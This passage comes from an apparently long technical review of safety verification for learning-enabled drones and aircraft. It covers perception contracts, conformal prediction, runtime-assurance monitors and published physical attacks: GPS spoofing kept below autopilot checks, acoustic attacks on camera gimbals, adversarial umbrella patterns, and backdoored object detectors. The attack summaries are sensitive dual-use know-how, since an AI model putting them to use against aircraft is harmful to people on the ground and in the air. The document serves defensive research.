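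After 12 rounds, the algorithm found a set of lighting conditions for which the aircraft was provably safe under the contract, and 92.4% of the sampled estimates satisfied the contract. The set has an irregular shape. Dim surroundings were usually unsafe, but they could be safe when the sun was 14 to 23 degrees from the runway direction. In normal brightness, a sun at the same angle caused glare that hid the runway points. All 30 simulated landings inside the safe set met the requirement, while eight of ten outside it failed. For a wider range of starting positions, the algorithm reported a counterexample instead, and all 30 simulations from there failed.

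The 30 successful landings produced about 30,000 estimates, of which 98.6% satisfied the contract. That leaves an average of 14 violations per landing, but the proof requires none, so it does not strictly apply to these flights. One landing left the region calculated in the proof but stayed within the safety boxes. The simulations are good evidence in themselves, although 30 successes out of 30 are still consistent with a failure rate of almost 10%. Mitra and colleagues list the guarantee from this method as non-probabilistic, which is accurate only when every estimate satisfies the contract.

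Li and colleagues had to use a weaker contract, requiring only 70% conformance, for a drone that flies through a series of gates, because the drone's perception was so sensitive to fog and light. In simulation, the drone completed all 20 flights in conditions the algorithm had accepted and failed 19 of 20 in other conditions.

### The weakest condition on the network

Engineers can also derive the contract from the safety requirement, without any data. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, start from a model of the taxiing aircraft's controller and motion, and let the network return any estimate at all, however wrong. A program marks the states in which the aircraft has left the taxiway or turned too far. It then works backward to find every estimate that would lead there. The sequences of estimates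 that remain form the weakest assumption A, which has the property

(network and camera satisfy A) ↔ (the whole system is safe)

Any stronger condition would rule out some networks that are in fact safe.

Suppose the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 m to the right of the line and points more than 11.7 degrees further right. With three classes each for position and heading, the network can return nine different estimates. Three of them are safe:

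- centre, heading right
- right, heading straight
- right, heading right

Each of these makes the controller turn left. The other six make it go straight or turn right, and the aircraft then violates a safety limit. The network's estimate of the position or heading can therefore be wrong in this situation, as long as the controller still turns left. This is a more useful training target than perfect accuracy because it allows harmless errors.

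The method handles fairly fine divisions. With 303 possible estimates, the model of the controller and aircraft had 92,709 states, and the program took 82 seconds to derive an assumption with 301 states. This version of the assumption refers only to the estimates, because the aircraft does not know its true state in flight, and is therefore stricter.

The derivation does not show that a real network satisfies the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider this infeasible to prove, so they estimated the probability of a violation from TaxiNet's confusion matrix. For both networks they compared, that probability approached 1 as the taxi run got longer.

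Mitra and colleagues describe a related tool, PACTI, which also uses the contracts of the system and the controller to derive what perception must guarantee. The user can set a minimum probability of success, so the derived contract can permit occasional errors that lead to failure.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts a limit on the error of the next flight without assuming any particular distribution of errors. Suppose engineers record the largest perception error in each of 99 flights. If the next flight is of the same kind, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. With probability 95%, it is therefore no larger than the 95th smallest of the recorded errors. In general, for N recorded values,

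Pr[ next value ≤ the k-th smallest recorded value ] ≥ 1 − α, where k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the recorded values and the next one are equally likely to occur in any order. Independent flights under the same conditions satisfy this requirement, but successive frames of one flight generally do not, so the example uses one value per flight. Errors can then persist for any length of time within a flight without violating exchangeability.

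A single error limit for the whole flight is often too loose, because a few difficult places determine it. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, December 2025) divides the state space into regions with separate limits. Each region i has a permitted failure probability αᵢ, and these add up to α. The probability that any limit fails is at most this sum, so all the limits hold together with probability at least 1 − α. A search program chooses the regions, and a reachability tool then computes where the vehicle can go if its errors stay within the limits.

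This method was compared with an earlier one that sets limits by time instead of place. The target confidence was 95% for both. In the first test, a simulated car must climb a hill using a blurred camera picture. In the second, a one-tenth-scale racing car takes a corner using a laser scanner. The table shows the version of each method with the smallest reachable set.

| | Hill car, by place | Hill car, by time | Racing car, by place | Racing car, by time |
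|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total size of reachable sets | 4.360 | 5.508 | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Test runs within the error limits | 95.2% | 94.2% | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Verification time (hours) | 256 | 48 | 213 | 196 |

Both tests used cars, not aircraft. For the hill car, limits that varied by place made the reachable sets 21% smaller, but verification took five times as long. For the racing car, the sets were almost the same size, and the proven distance from the wall rose by about a centimetre, to 21 cm.

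A 95% guarantee allows one run in 20 to leave the calculated region, which is far too many for most aircraft. Stricter guarantees need more data, because k cannot be larger than N. Engineers would have to record at least 999,999 flights to limit the risk to one in a million this way. The guarantee also covers starting positions drawn at random, so it doesn't apply to the worst starting position. A new controller would need new recordings, because it would take the vehicle to different places.

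### Why an attacker defeats sampling guarantees

All of these estimates describe how often errors occur when conditions are drawn in the same way as the sample. An attacker, however, selects conditions deliberately. If a network is wrong on 1% of images, an attacker who can recognise or create those images can make it wrong every time, even though the measured accuracy is still correct for ordinary flights.

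Collecting more images of ordinary flights does not make these guarantees hold under attack. More images narrow the confidence interval around the average error, but an attacker looks for the worst case. An attack changes the error probabilities, so those measured in the confusion matrix no longer apply. It also undermines conformal prediction, because an attacked flight differs in kind from the recorded ones and its error is no longer equally likely to fall at each rank among theirs. Adding recorded attacks to the data would help only if future attacks resembled them, and an attacker who knows what the data contain can try a different attack.

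A general bound shows how much protection is left. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that ordinary and attacked conditions give to any event. Then

Pr(failure under attack) ≤ Pr(failure in ordinary conditions) + d

If the attacker lays a white strip on a runway and none of the sampled pictures of that runway contained one, d is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Across a whole fleet, an attacker who interferes with one flight in 1,000 can raise the overall failure rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. An operator may find that acceptable, but this fleet-wide limit does not protect the flights the attacker chooses.

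None of the studies above tested against an attacker. Geng and colleagues present their blurred images as a test of changed conditions, since the network had been trained on sharp ones. However, they set the limits using flights with the same blur as the test flights, so the limits might not hold if someone smeared the lens afterwards.

### Possible replies

One reply is to drop the probabilities and make the contract cover everything the attacker can do. Păsăreanu and colleagues derive an assumption of this kind, letting perception be arbitrarily wrong because they wanted guarantees under attack. The assumption specifies exactly which wrong estimates the attacker must not be able to cause. An attacker who fully controls the image can cause all of them, so the aircraft is safe only if some other measure limits the attack.

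If an attacker can make only small pixel changes, engineers could combine measured errors with solver proofs about the network. For example, if estimates from ordinary pictures are within 1 m of the truth, and a solver proves that such changes shift an estimate by at most 0.5 m, then a contract that allows errors of 1.5 m covers this attacker. But the proof applies only to the pictures the solver examined, so engineers again need a sample to extend it to new pictures. The attack can also steer the aircraft to places that the sample hardly covers.

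Another response is to detect that conditions have changed and withdraw the guarantee. Peper and colleagues collect new runs in the place where the system will operate and calculate how likely it is that the true error probabilities there still lie within the model's ranges. For the waypoint agent, this confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78 in familiar conditions. When they added a constant error to the estimates, the confidence fell to zero in all ten cases. The agent's success rate in those cases ranged from 2.5% to 50.5%.

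The separation is clear, but the ten errors were large, between 2.45 and 3 units in an area 12 units wide. The researchers left out smaller errors because they could not tell whether those cases were outside the model, and an attacker could aim for errors of that size. The method also needs many runs under the changed conditions (1,000 in each of these cases), and an attack on a single flight does not provide enough. The overall confidence is the median over all tiles, so it can remain high when the errors change in fewer than half of them, and altering one short stretch of runway might not affect it at all.

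Operators can also restrict flights to conditions in which perception works well. The landing study supports this for ordinary hazards. From the narrower range of starting positions, every simulated landing in permitted light succeeded and most in excluded light failed. The restriction also helps against an attacker who can choose only the timing, because it rules out the worst light. Within the permitted set, though, 92.4% is an average over many combinations of brightness and sun angle, and an attacker could wait for the worst of them. Engineers would therefore have to require good conformance for each combination separately. Even then, the restriction covers only brightness and sun angle, so it would not prevent a landing on a runway with a strip of tape across it.

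## Attack experiments on sensors and perception

Each proof or estimate described so far assumes a limit on the attacker, who can change each pixel only slightly, shift a measurement only by a set amount, or produce only images that a camera model can generate. Researchers who attack real drones need signals and patterns that work at a distance and on a moving aircraft, but the changes they make to images or measurements don't have to be small.

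### False satellite signals

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. Civilian GPS signals have no encryption or authentication, so an attacker can transmit stronger imitations and make the receiver calculate a false position. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) reports that most small drones rely on GPS alone to follow waypoints, respect geofences and return home. A false position can therefore disrupt both the mission and the fallback of returning home. A drone that loses its radio link may satisfy the formula requiring it to return home while flying somewhere else.

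In *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues (2022) transmitted false GPS signals to commercial DJI and Autel drones in a controlled chamber. The drones were vulnerable, but controlling their movement completely required carefully adjusting the signals in real time.

Autopilots compare satellite positions with their own estimates and reject positions that differ too much. *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) reports tests with PX4 in which an attack shifted the estimated latitude by 0.0003 degrees, or about 33 m, every three seconds without exceeding the limit of this check. At that rate the error passes 600 m within a minute. The check limits how fast the error can grow but not how large it becomes, so an engineer can't use it to justify the fixed error limit η in a closed-loop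 proof.

Most defences for single drones ignore GPS offsets of up to 10 m because these look like ordinary GPS error, according to *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026). A single drone can often tolerate such an offset, but each drone in a swarm steers by the positions of its neighbours, so a small error in one drone's position can make others collide. A proof would therefore have to cover the whole swarm and include the error in the positions that the drones share.

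Another defence compares several receivers at known distances from each other, since a simple transmitter gives all of them the same false position. *GNSS-WASP* (Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that shifts the reported position of every receiver in an area while keeping the distances between those positions almost unchanged. The attacker needs at least four closely synchronised transmitters above the area, which drones could carry, but doesn't need to know the victims' exact positions. The researchers tested the attack in simulation and on real receivers. For two receivers about 10 m apart, the distance between the false positions was wrong by 0.97 m on average at locations 1,000 m from the reference point. The false positions also follow each receiver's true movements, so they agree with its motion sensors. A dedicated array of widely spaced receivers can still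 detect the attack by collecting errors over time, but this delays detection.

Authentication protects satellite navigation less well than it protected the radio commands in HACMS. A receiver relies on knowing when a signal left the satellite and when it arrived, so an attacker can mislead it by delaying a genuine signal. Tibaldo and colleagues cite an attack that used this kind of delay to bypass the authentication of Galileo, the European satellite navigation system.

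### Sound against a camera mount

Drones measure rotation with gyroscopes, which contain tiny vibrating masses that sound can disturb. Many also have an optical flow sensor, a downward-facing camera that measures drift over the ground. Early attacks on both sensors worked only at short range. *DoubleStar* (2021) gives a range of about 10 cm for sound attacks on gyroscopes and up to 3 m for an optical flow attack that worked while the drone was holding its position.

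A newer experiment, *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026), uses sound to make a drone follow the wrong person. It targets the gimbal, a motorised mount that uses gyroscope readings to keep the camera steady. Sound at the right frequency produces a false reading of rotation, and the gimbal turns the camera to compensate. The tracking software relies on its target moving smoothly from one frame to the next, so when the view drifts, it can switch to someone else nearby.

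The attacker needs an identical gimbal to study in advance and must be able to observe the drone and both people during the attack. In the main version, the attacker also attaches a small device to the drone, for example by posing as a maintenance technician. The attacker doesn't need access to the drone's video or knowledge of its tracking software.

In simulations with five tracking programs and the measured characteristics of two commercial gimbals, the attack made the tracker switch to the wrong target in 75.0% of trials and switch or lose its target in 93.6%. Without an attack, switches were rare, although strong wind made one program lose its target in 75% of trials. In bench tests of a real drone, with ten trials per program for an attached device and ten for a loudspeaker, the switching rate was between 60% and 100%.

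The flight test used the built-in tracking of a commercial drone that hovered at about 5 m with the device attached. The drone switched targets in six of ten trials and lost its target in two others. The 95% confidence interval for the switching rate is 26% to 88%. The 95.5% success rate that the paper reports for its physical tests counts both switches and lost targets, and 100 of the 110 trials were bench tests.

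Tracking programs designed to be robust were often easier to mislead. DaSiamRPN, which is meant to ignore objects that resemble its target, switched targets in 93–97% of simulated trials, compared with 56–59% for the simpler SORT. Li and colleagues explain that robust trackers tend to keep a corrupted track when others would lose the target. Doubling the frame rate to 60 frames per second made the attack less effective because the view moved less between frames.

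### An umbrella that draws drones closer

Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, printed patterns on umbrellas to make a drone approach the person it is following. Many of these drones control their distance through the size of the box that the tracker draws around its target. In the pinhole model, a person of height H at distance D has a height of FH/D in the picture, where F is the focal length. The drone moves to keep the box at its starting height, FH/D₀. If the pattern makes the tracker draw a box that is only a fraction r of the correct height, the drone settles where

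r × FH/D = FH/D₀, so D = rD₀

If the drone starts 12 m away and r = 0.5, it ends up 6 m away. Some patterns contain nested shapes that shrink the box further as the drone gets closer.

The researchers first assumed that the attacker knew the tracking network completely. An experimenter carried the drone forward, instead of flying it, until the tracking box returned to its original size, which approximates what the controller would do. With two nested patterns, each made for a different network, the drone came within 0.5 m in every trial.

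They then flew three commercial drones, ten times each, without knowing how their tracking worked. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 m away. It came within 9 m, the assumed range of a net gun, in 60% of flights and within 6 m in 30%, but never crashed. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1, which follow at about 2 m, crashed in 60% and 80% of flights, respectively. Only one of the printed patterns worked on all three drones. It looks roughly like a standing person, and the researchers had designed it for a tracking network they had chosen.

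That pattern had done poorly in tests on recorded images, with an average success score of 18.2% against networks other than the one it was made for. The score averages over strict and lenient definitions of success and treats each image separately. In flight, each wrong bounding box can move the drone closer and change the next image, so a low success rate in an open-loop test is weak evidence that an attack will fail in the closed loop.

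### Tampered training data

An attacker can also act long before the flight, by altering part of the training data. This is called a backdoor attack, and the trained network works normally until a chosen object, the trigger, appears in the image. *BadDet+* (2026) describes two main forms for object detectors, in which the network either mislabels the object marked with the trigger or doesn't report it at all. In the second form, the network could fail to report a runway obstacle such as a vehicle with a trigger sticker.

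Attackers usually plant a backdoor in an object detector by adding a digital patch to some of the training pictures and changing their labels. *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors* (Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested such backdoors with physical trigger objects in videos filmed from moving cars and drones, and found that the usual method did not produce effective attacks. A new method designed for object detectors was "remarkably successful", even when the altered pictures kept their correct labels, and the defences examined gave little protection. The study covers the detection of traffic signs and vehicles in video, so it does not measure how an aircraft would respond to detection errors.

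Backdoor attacks on aerial pictures have had mixed results. In an example from *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025), a network labelled two marked objects as cars although the trigger was very small. An attempt to make cars disappear failed as a backdoor because the network also missed the cars in pictures without the trigger, which ordinary testing would probably reveal.

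### Comparison with the threat models used in proofs

The table compares the four attacks with the assumptions behind the proofs and estimates in earlier sections.

| Attack | Small pixel changes | Bounded state error | Surrogate images | Sampled errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False satellite position (Sathaye and colleagues) | Outside, since the attack does not alter the picture | Inside while the error stays below the limit | Outside, unless the model also includes a false position | Outside |
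| Sound against the gimbal (Li and colleagues) | Outside, since the whole view moves | Inside only if the model includes the camera's angle and a large enough error in it | Inside only if the surrogate can draw the turned view | Outside |
| Printed umbrella (Xie and colleagues) | Outside | Inside only if the proof allows a large enough error in distance | Inside only if the surrogate can draw the pattern | Outside |
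| Backdoor with a physical trigger (Doan and colleagues) | Inside only if the trigger stays within the pixel limit | Inside only if the proof allows the object to be missed or mislabelled | Inside only if the surrogate can draw the trigger | Outside |

Because the errors are sampled from ordinary flights, they cover none of the attacks. Backdoors are especially hard to find by sampling, since a well-made one leaves the network's accuracy on ordinary images unchanged.

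The gimbal attack is far beyond the camera movements in current solver proofs. At the highest rotation speed in the simulations, 2.92 radians per second, the camera turns about 5.6 degrees between two pictures at 30 frames a second. The MetaRoom proofs described earlier cover rotations of 0.00025 degrees, about 22,000 times less. A larger limit would not solve the problem, because each picture shows the real scene and the tracker's box contains a real person. The error is that this is no longer the person the operator selected. A property of single pictures can't express that, so the requirement has to cover the whole flight:

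□ (followedPerson = selectedPerson)

Bounded state error is the most adaptable of the four assumptions because it applies whatever causes the error. But including an attack in the threat model does not make the aircraft safe. When the umbrella holds a drone at 6 m instead of 12 m, the distance implied by the box is wrong by 100% of the true distance. The proof for HorizontalCAS, the example collision avoidance system, already failed when the intruder's position could be wrong by 5% of its distance. A verifier that allowed the umbrella's error would probably find a collision, and that result would be correct. The engineer would then need another source of distance, or a controller that stops approaching before it reaches the person.

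*Secure Safety Filter* (2025) presents a safety module designed to guarantee safe flight under sensor attack without assuming in advance that any sensor is trustworthy, and reports tests on a real drone. Any such guarantee must assume some limit on the attack, because an attacker who controls every sensor can make a dangerous flight produce the same readings as a safe one.

A solver's proof about a network holds even if an attacker tampered with the training data, because the solver analyses the finished network. If it proves that an ACAS Xu network never advises "clear of conflict" in a range of encounters, no backdoor can produce that advice there. This protection is weak for image networks, because a trigger such as a sticker on a vehicle usually changes some pixels by more than the proof allows. The protection is also lost if the property being proved comes from the tampered data, as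 it could with the ACAS Xu guarantees derived from groups of training inputs. If an attacker has changed the labels in such a group, the solver may prove that the network always gives the advice the attacker chose.

### Certified defences against patches

Some defences replace the limit on pixel values with a limit on area. The attacker may change in any way the pixels inside one patch, but the patch can't exceed a certain size. One type of certified defence divides the picture into overlapping strips, classifies each strip separately and takes the label with the most votes. A patch can affect only the votes of the strips it touches.

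Suppose a picture is 200 pixels wide and a strip 10 pixels wide starts at every column, wrapping around at the right edge. A patch 20 pixels wide then touches at most 20 + 10 − 1 = 29 strips. In the worst case, the attacker moves all 29 votes from the leading label to the second, which reduces the lead by 58. If "runway clear" leads "runway blocked" by 140 votes to 60, no patch of this size can change the result. If the vote is 120 to 80, the picture has no certificate. A patch 40 pixels wide can change the lead by 98 votes, so fewer pictures qualify as the permitted patch grows. Each strip also contains less information than the whole picture, which can lower accuracy even without an attack.

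An aircraft could check this condition in flight because it depends only on the votes, unlike the perception requirements that refer to the aircraft's true position. If the lead in the current picture is more than 58, no single patch of the permitted size caused the result. The label can still be wrong for another reason, such as glare.

Tracking is harder to protect because a tracker outputs the position and size of a box, and errors carry over from one picture to the next. Xie and colleagues note that certified defences mainly address wrong labels, and they knew of none made for networks that track a single object. The umbrella also takes up more of the picture as the drone approaches. For a camera with a 60-degree horizontal view and 4:3 pictures, an umbrella 1 m across fills about 0.5% of the picture at 12 m, 2.2% at 6 m and 20% at 2 m. A certificate for patches covering up to 2% of the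 picture would apply at the start of the attack, but not by the time the drone was within 6 m. Many trackers analyse only the area around their target, where the umbrella's share is larger.

### What successes and failures show

When an attack fails, a better one may still exist. Doan and colleagues' first backdoors did not work in the physical world, but their new method did. In the umbrella experiments, PercepGuard, a program that checks for implausible movements of the tracking box, detected the original patterns in 60.7% of cases on average. After Xie and colleagues redesigned the patterns to produce plausible boxes, it detected only 2.8%. Even for a fixed attack, a few failures give little information about its success rate. The DJI Mini 4 Pro did not crash in any of its ten flights, but this is consistent with a crash rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

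Laboratory success may not carry over to flight. The loudspeaker version of the gimbal attack worked on a bench, but the flight test used a device attached to the drone. Li and colleagues left crowded scenes to future work, so their results apply to two people in an otherwise empty area. The patterns that worked every time on the hand-carried drone were made for known networks, and the commercial drones resisted all but one of the umbrellas. A chamber test of false satellite signals leaves out wind and the difficulty of following a distant drone.

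One successful attack in flight is enough to refute an assumption. If the safety argument for a following drone assumes that its distance estimate is never wrong by more than 5 m, one flight in which an umbrella draws the drone from 12 m away to less than 6 m shows that the assumption is false. A proof that relies on the assumption then no longer covers that drone, although the success rate still matters for estimating how often the attack would work.

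## Monitors and fallback controllers in flight

Runtime assurance lets engineers fly a learned controller that they cannot prove safe. The learned controller flies the aircraft, a monitor checks the aircraft's state many times a second, and a simple verified controller takes over if necessary, while it can still keep the aircraft safe. The idea comes from the Simplex architecture, which engineers first used to test new controllers on safety-critical machines, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). The fallback does not have to do the learned controller's job, a point that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental. For example, a delivery drone's fallback might only make the drone stop and hover.

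### What has to be proved

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, state the conditions under which switching is safe. Let S be the set of safe states, F the fallback controller and Δ the time between checks. Reach(s, ∗, t) contains every state the aircraft could get into within time t from state s under any controller at all, and Reach(s, F, t) contains those it could get into under the fallback. At each check, the monitor switches to the fallback if

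Reach(s, ∗, 2Δ) ⊄ S

The engineer has to prove that the fallback, started from any safe state, keeps the aircraft safe for any length of time:

Reach(S, F, ∞) ⊆ S

Both controllers must also run at least once in every interval Δ. The monitor returns control to the learned controller only in a smaller set of states S′, and for this set the engineer has to prove

Reach(S′, ∗, 2Δ) ⊆ S

Suppose a check finds that no controller could take the aircraft out of S within 2Δ. The learned controller then keeps control until the next check, when the aircraft is still at least Δ away from leaving S. If that check fails, the fallback starts within Δ, while the aircraft is still in S, and keeps it safe from there.

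This argument relies on only one property of the learned controller, the range of commands it can give. The proof therefore also covers a network with a backdoor, or one that an attacker has taken over, as long as the attacker cannot reach the monitor or the fallback. Isolation of the kind seL4 provides can meet that condition.

### A geofence and its sensors

The set S must contain only states from which the drone can still stop inside the geofence. A drone flying at full speed one metre inside the boundary has not yet broken any rule, but no fallback can stop it in time.

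Suppose a drone with a top speed v of 15 m/s flies straight at the fence. It can brake at b = 5 m/s², and up to τ = 0.5 s can pass before braking starts. The switch must come at a distance of

vτ + v²/(2b) = 15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 5) = 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 m

This is Desai and colleagues' rule with a check every 0.25 s. A drone that barely passes a check at 30 m is 26.25 m away at the next check, which triggers the switch to the fallback. The fallback starts at most 0.25 s later, when the drone is still at least 22.5 m away, the distance it needs to stop.

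Now suppose an attacker can falsify the position by up to 10 m. The monitor may read 30 m when the drone is only 20 m from the fence. After the delay, 12.5 m remain, so the drone crosses the fence at 10 m/s and stops 10 m beyond it. To be safe, the monitor must switch controllers at a reading of 40 m.

False speed readings are dangerous too. If the monitor reads 10 m/s when the true speed is 15 m/s, it calculates a stopping distance of only 15 m, and the drone crosses the fence at about 12 m/s. False position readings can also make the fallback fail after the monitor has correctly switched to it. A drone that hovers by satellite navigation moves to keep its position reading constant, so a slowly drifting false position can carry it over the fence.

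The monitor's sensors therefore belong in the threat model. Desai and colleagues assume that the aircraft's state estimates are trustworthy and accurate within known limits. The satellite attack on PX4 described in the previous section shifted the estimated position by about 33 m every three seconds, so an engineer who allows for 10 m of position error needs independent evidence that the error will stay within that limit.

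### Flights with a fallback

To show why a drone might need such protection, Desai and colleagues flew one around four waypoints with PX4's own low-level controllers. At high speed, it overshot into areas occupied by obstacles. A controller trained from data usually followed a figure-of-eight course but sometimes strayed dangerously far from it. The researchers then divided the drone's software into three protected modules, for planning a route, following it and landing before the battery ran out. They report that the protected software kept both simulated and real drones safe, even when they added faults to the unverified controller. The obstacles were stationary and known in advance, and the study left out wind.

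*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flight tests of a similar safeguard on the VISTA F-16, a full-size research jet. The pilot deliberately flew at a geofence, and the software, which uses barrier functions, turned the jet parallel to the fence and returned control when the pilot steered away. When the pilot turned hard toward the fence again with the nose down, the software enforced both the fence and a minimum altitude. The tests are good evidence that an automatic limit can override an uncooperative controller, but that controller was a human pilot, not a neural network.

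*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) examines plans to fly a neural controller on the same aircraft or a research Learjet. Those aircraft have collision and geofence monitors. Unlike unmanned aircraft, they also have a separate system that hands control to a safety pilot when the experiment exceeds set limits.

### From written requirements to flight monitors

NASA's Monitoring ICAROUS project generates monitors from written requirements for ICAROUS, the autonomy software whose decision module Humphrey and Muñoz model-checked. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* follows one requirement through the process, that the aircraft must stay at least 250 ft horizontally or 50 ft vertically from any intruder while flying. An engineer enters it in FRET, a tool that accepts a restricted form of English with set places for the component, the timing and the required response. FRET produces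 a temporal logic formula equivalent to

□ (flightMode → (horizontalDistance > 250 ∨ verticalDistance > 50))

Another tool, Ogma, translates the formula into Copilot, a language for monitors. Copilot generates C code whose memory use and running time are predictable.

Writing the requirement as a formula means choosing between "and" and "or", a choice that English can leave unclear. The paper describes the matching ICAROUS setting as 250 ft horizontally and 50 ft vertically. An intruder 1,000 ft directly overhead satisfies the formula with "or" but would violate it with "and". The formula also differs from the English at exactly 250 ft, which satisfies "at least" but not ">".

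This monitor alerts the operator but does not steer the aircraft, and the alert comes only after separation has been lost. If two aircraft approach head-on at a combined 200 ft/s, an alert at 250 ft leaves 1.25 seconds before they collide. The paper describes the project as work in progress and reports no flights.

A monitor can instead predict conflicts before they happen. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026) implemented such a monitor in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*. It raises an alarm if two aircraft are too close, or soon will be on their current courses. The two aircraft in the earlier right-of-way example will pass 300 m apart in 30 seconds. With limits of 500 m and 35 seconds, they already meet the horizontal part of the alarm condition. An alarm also requires the aircraft to be too close vertically, or about to reach the same height.

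The paper mainly describes CopilotVerifier, a tool that proves that the generated C code raises the same alarms as the Copilot specification for every sequence of inputs. It shows that if the states of the specification and the code match before a step, they still match after it. During development, the tool exposed memory errors and incorrect code in Copilot. In one case, the C code computed the sign of zero as 1 instead of 0.

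CopilotVerifier proved in less than a second that the look-ahead monitor's code matches its specification. It checks only that both apply the same floating-point operations in the same order, not what those operations compute, so rounding could still cause a wrong alarm. The proof also relies on the Clang compiler.

Copilot monitors have flown on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. They gave advance warning of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. The team checked the monitors with CopilotVerifier's proofs and with randomised tests for crashes, running time and memory use. Scott and colleagues do not report how many warnings the monitors gave or how many were false.

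### Diagnosing attacks on board

A warning is more useful if it distinguishes an attack from a broken sensor. *R2U2* (Moosbrugger, Rozier and Schumann, 2017) describes a monitor designed for this purpose and applies it to NASA's DragonEye, a small drone with a 1.1 m wingspan. The monitor runs on a separate board with a configurable chip. In the tested version, a task on the flight computer sends the board 128 signals five times a second. That task has the lowest priority, so it does not delay the flight software. If it gets no processor time, the board detects the missing data but cannot determine the cause.

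R2U2 evaluates temporal logic formulas during flight. Some cannot be decided immediately. For example, if a drone must turn for home within five steps of losing its link, the result after two steps may be "maybe". A Bayesian network then uses the results to calculate the most probable cause of the violations from their overall pattern.

Moosbrugger and colleagues look for suspicious inputs, such as a command to restart the flight software in mid-air, repeated waypoints or a sudden change in GPS signal strength. Each can have an innocent cause, so they also look for unusual behaviour afterwards. Suppose attackers forge GPS signals on one flight in 10,000, and this always causes a sudden signal change, which also occurs on 1% of ordinary flights. Given a signal change alone, the probability of an attack is only about 1%. If the drone also drifts, as it does in 90% of attacks but on only 1%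 of ordinary flights with a signal change, the probability rises to about 47%. An attacker who takes over the signal smoothly would not cause the sudden signal change.

The researchers tested attacks through the ground station, attempts to hijack the drone with a second ground station, and false GPS signals. Many of the test flights were simulations. The survey *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018) objects that the monitor is itself a new, unprotected target. Moosbrugger and colleagues designed the chip so that attackers cannot reprogram it in flight. This gave less protection in the version they tested, because its signal processing and Bayesian calculations ran as ordinary software on the same board. They also did not consider attacks through compromised flight software, which could send the monitor false data.

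*RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020) describes a monitor for superARTIS, an unmanned research helicopter. The team replayed recordings of past missions on a copy of the aircraft's computer. The monitor checked a geofence and the rate at which the GPS module delivered data, and the GPS check raised no alarm in either of two flights. Because the monitor could not influence the aircraft, the replays provide evidence about detection but not recovery. The team had cleared the monitor for a flight test.

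### Checking the order of radio messages

MAVLink, the message format that many drones and ground stations share, defines what each message contains but does not enforce the order of messages. To upload a mission, the ground station announces the number of waypoints, and the drone requests them one at a time and confirms when it has them all. The open-source autopilot ArduPilot once had a flaw that let a drone accept fewer waypoints than announced and fill the gaps with waypoints from an earlier flight. The drone flew this mixed route normally, and every message was well formed.

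Amorim, Gazzillo and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Level Types to Low-Level Monitors*, built a checker called PLATUM that sits between the ground station and the drone and blocks messages that break the rules. One rule is

□ (uploadConfirmed → waypointsReceived = waypointsAnnounced)

An engineer describes the permitted message exchange, including limits on the values in each message. PLATUM checks the description for ambiguous choices, dead ends, loops without messages and jumps to undefined states. It then generates a small C program that tracks the exchange.

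In simulated uploads of 100 waypoints, PLATUM took 13.33 microseconds to check a message, compared with 56.74 for an earlier tool, DATUM. The connecting software accounted for 9.11 of the 13.33 microseconds. These times come from a desktop computer, and no aircraft flew with the checker. Amorim and colleagues did not prove that the C program accepts only permitted conversations and left this to future work. PLATUM therefore gives weaker assurance than Copilot, where CopilotVerifier checks the generated code itself.

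The evaluation measured speed and memory use, not false alarms. The published rules allow one request per waypoint, but a drone may have to repeat a request if the radio loses a message, so a checker that followed the rules strictly could block a legitimate upload. It would also accept a correctly ordered mission that leads into a mountain. A geofence or terrain monitor would have to catch that mission.

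Amorim and colleagues argue that physics-based monitors such as R2U2 miss attacks that leave the drone's motion normal. But R2U2 also examines commands, so an engineer could add a rule to it about the order of an upload.

### Monitors alongside a synthesised controller

A monitor also needs a response that does not conflict with the mission. One approach to reactive synthesis puts the monitors' rules into the same specification as the mission. *Unified Monitor and Controller Synthesis for Securing Complex Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with this approach, the controller grew exponentially with the number of risky commands it monitored, and synthesis failed at five. Separate monitors handled seven commands, the most tested, and the time to generate the monitors grew linearly. Separate monitors can also use deadlines and the "until" operator, which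 the synthesis method cannot express.

The new design gives each action a priority from 1 to 10. Returning to the launch point, for example, has priority 9 and overrides a mission with priority 5. Some responses, such as hovering after a suspected GPS attack, interrupt the mission without ending it, so Yang and colleagues add them to the mission specification. The other responses stay outside the specification, which keeps the controller small, but the synthesis guarantee does not cover them.

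Yang and colleagues simulated a rescue with three drones, in which one monitor detected a malicious command from the oscillation the command caused. The monitor analysed 1,024 pitch measurements taken 40 milliseconds apart and found a peak at 0.78 cycles per second. A full set of measurements covers about 41 seconds, so a drone could oscillate for much of that time before the alarm. The team reports no false-alarm rate and no real flights. Their drones respond to false GPS signals by hovering, which would require a source of position other than GPS.

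### Monitoring learned perception

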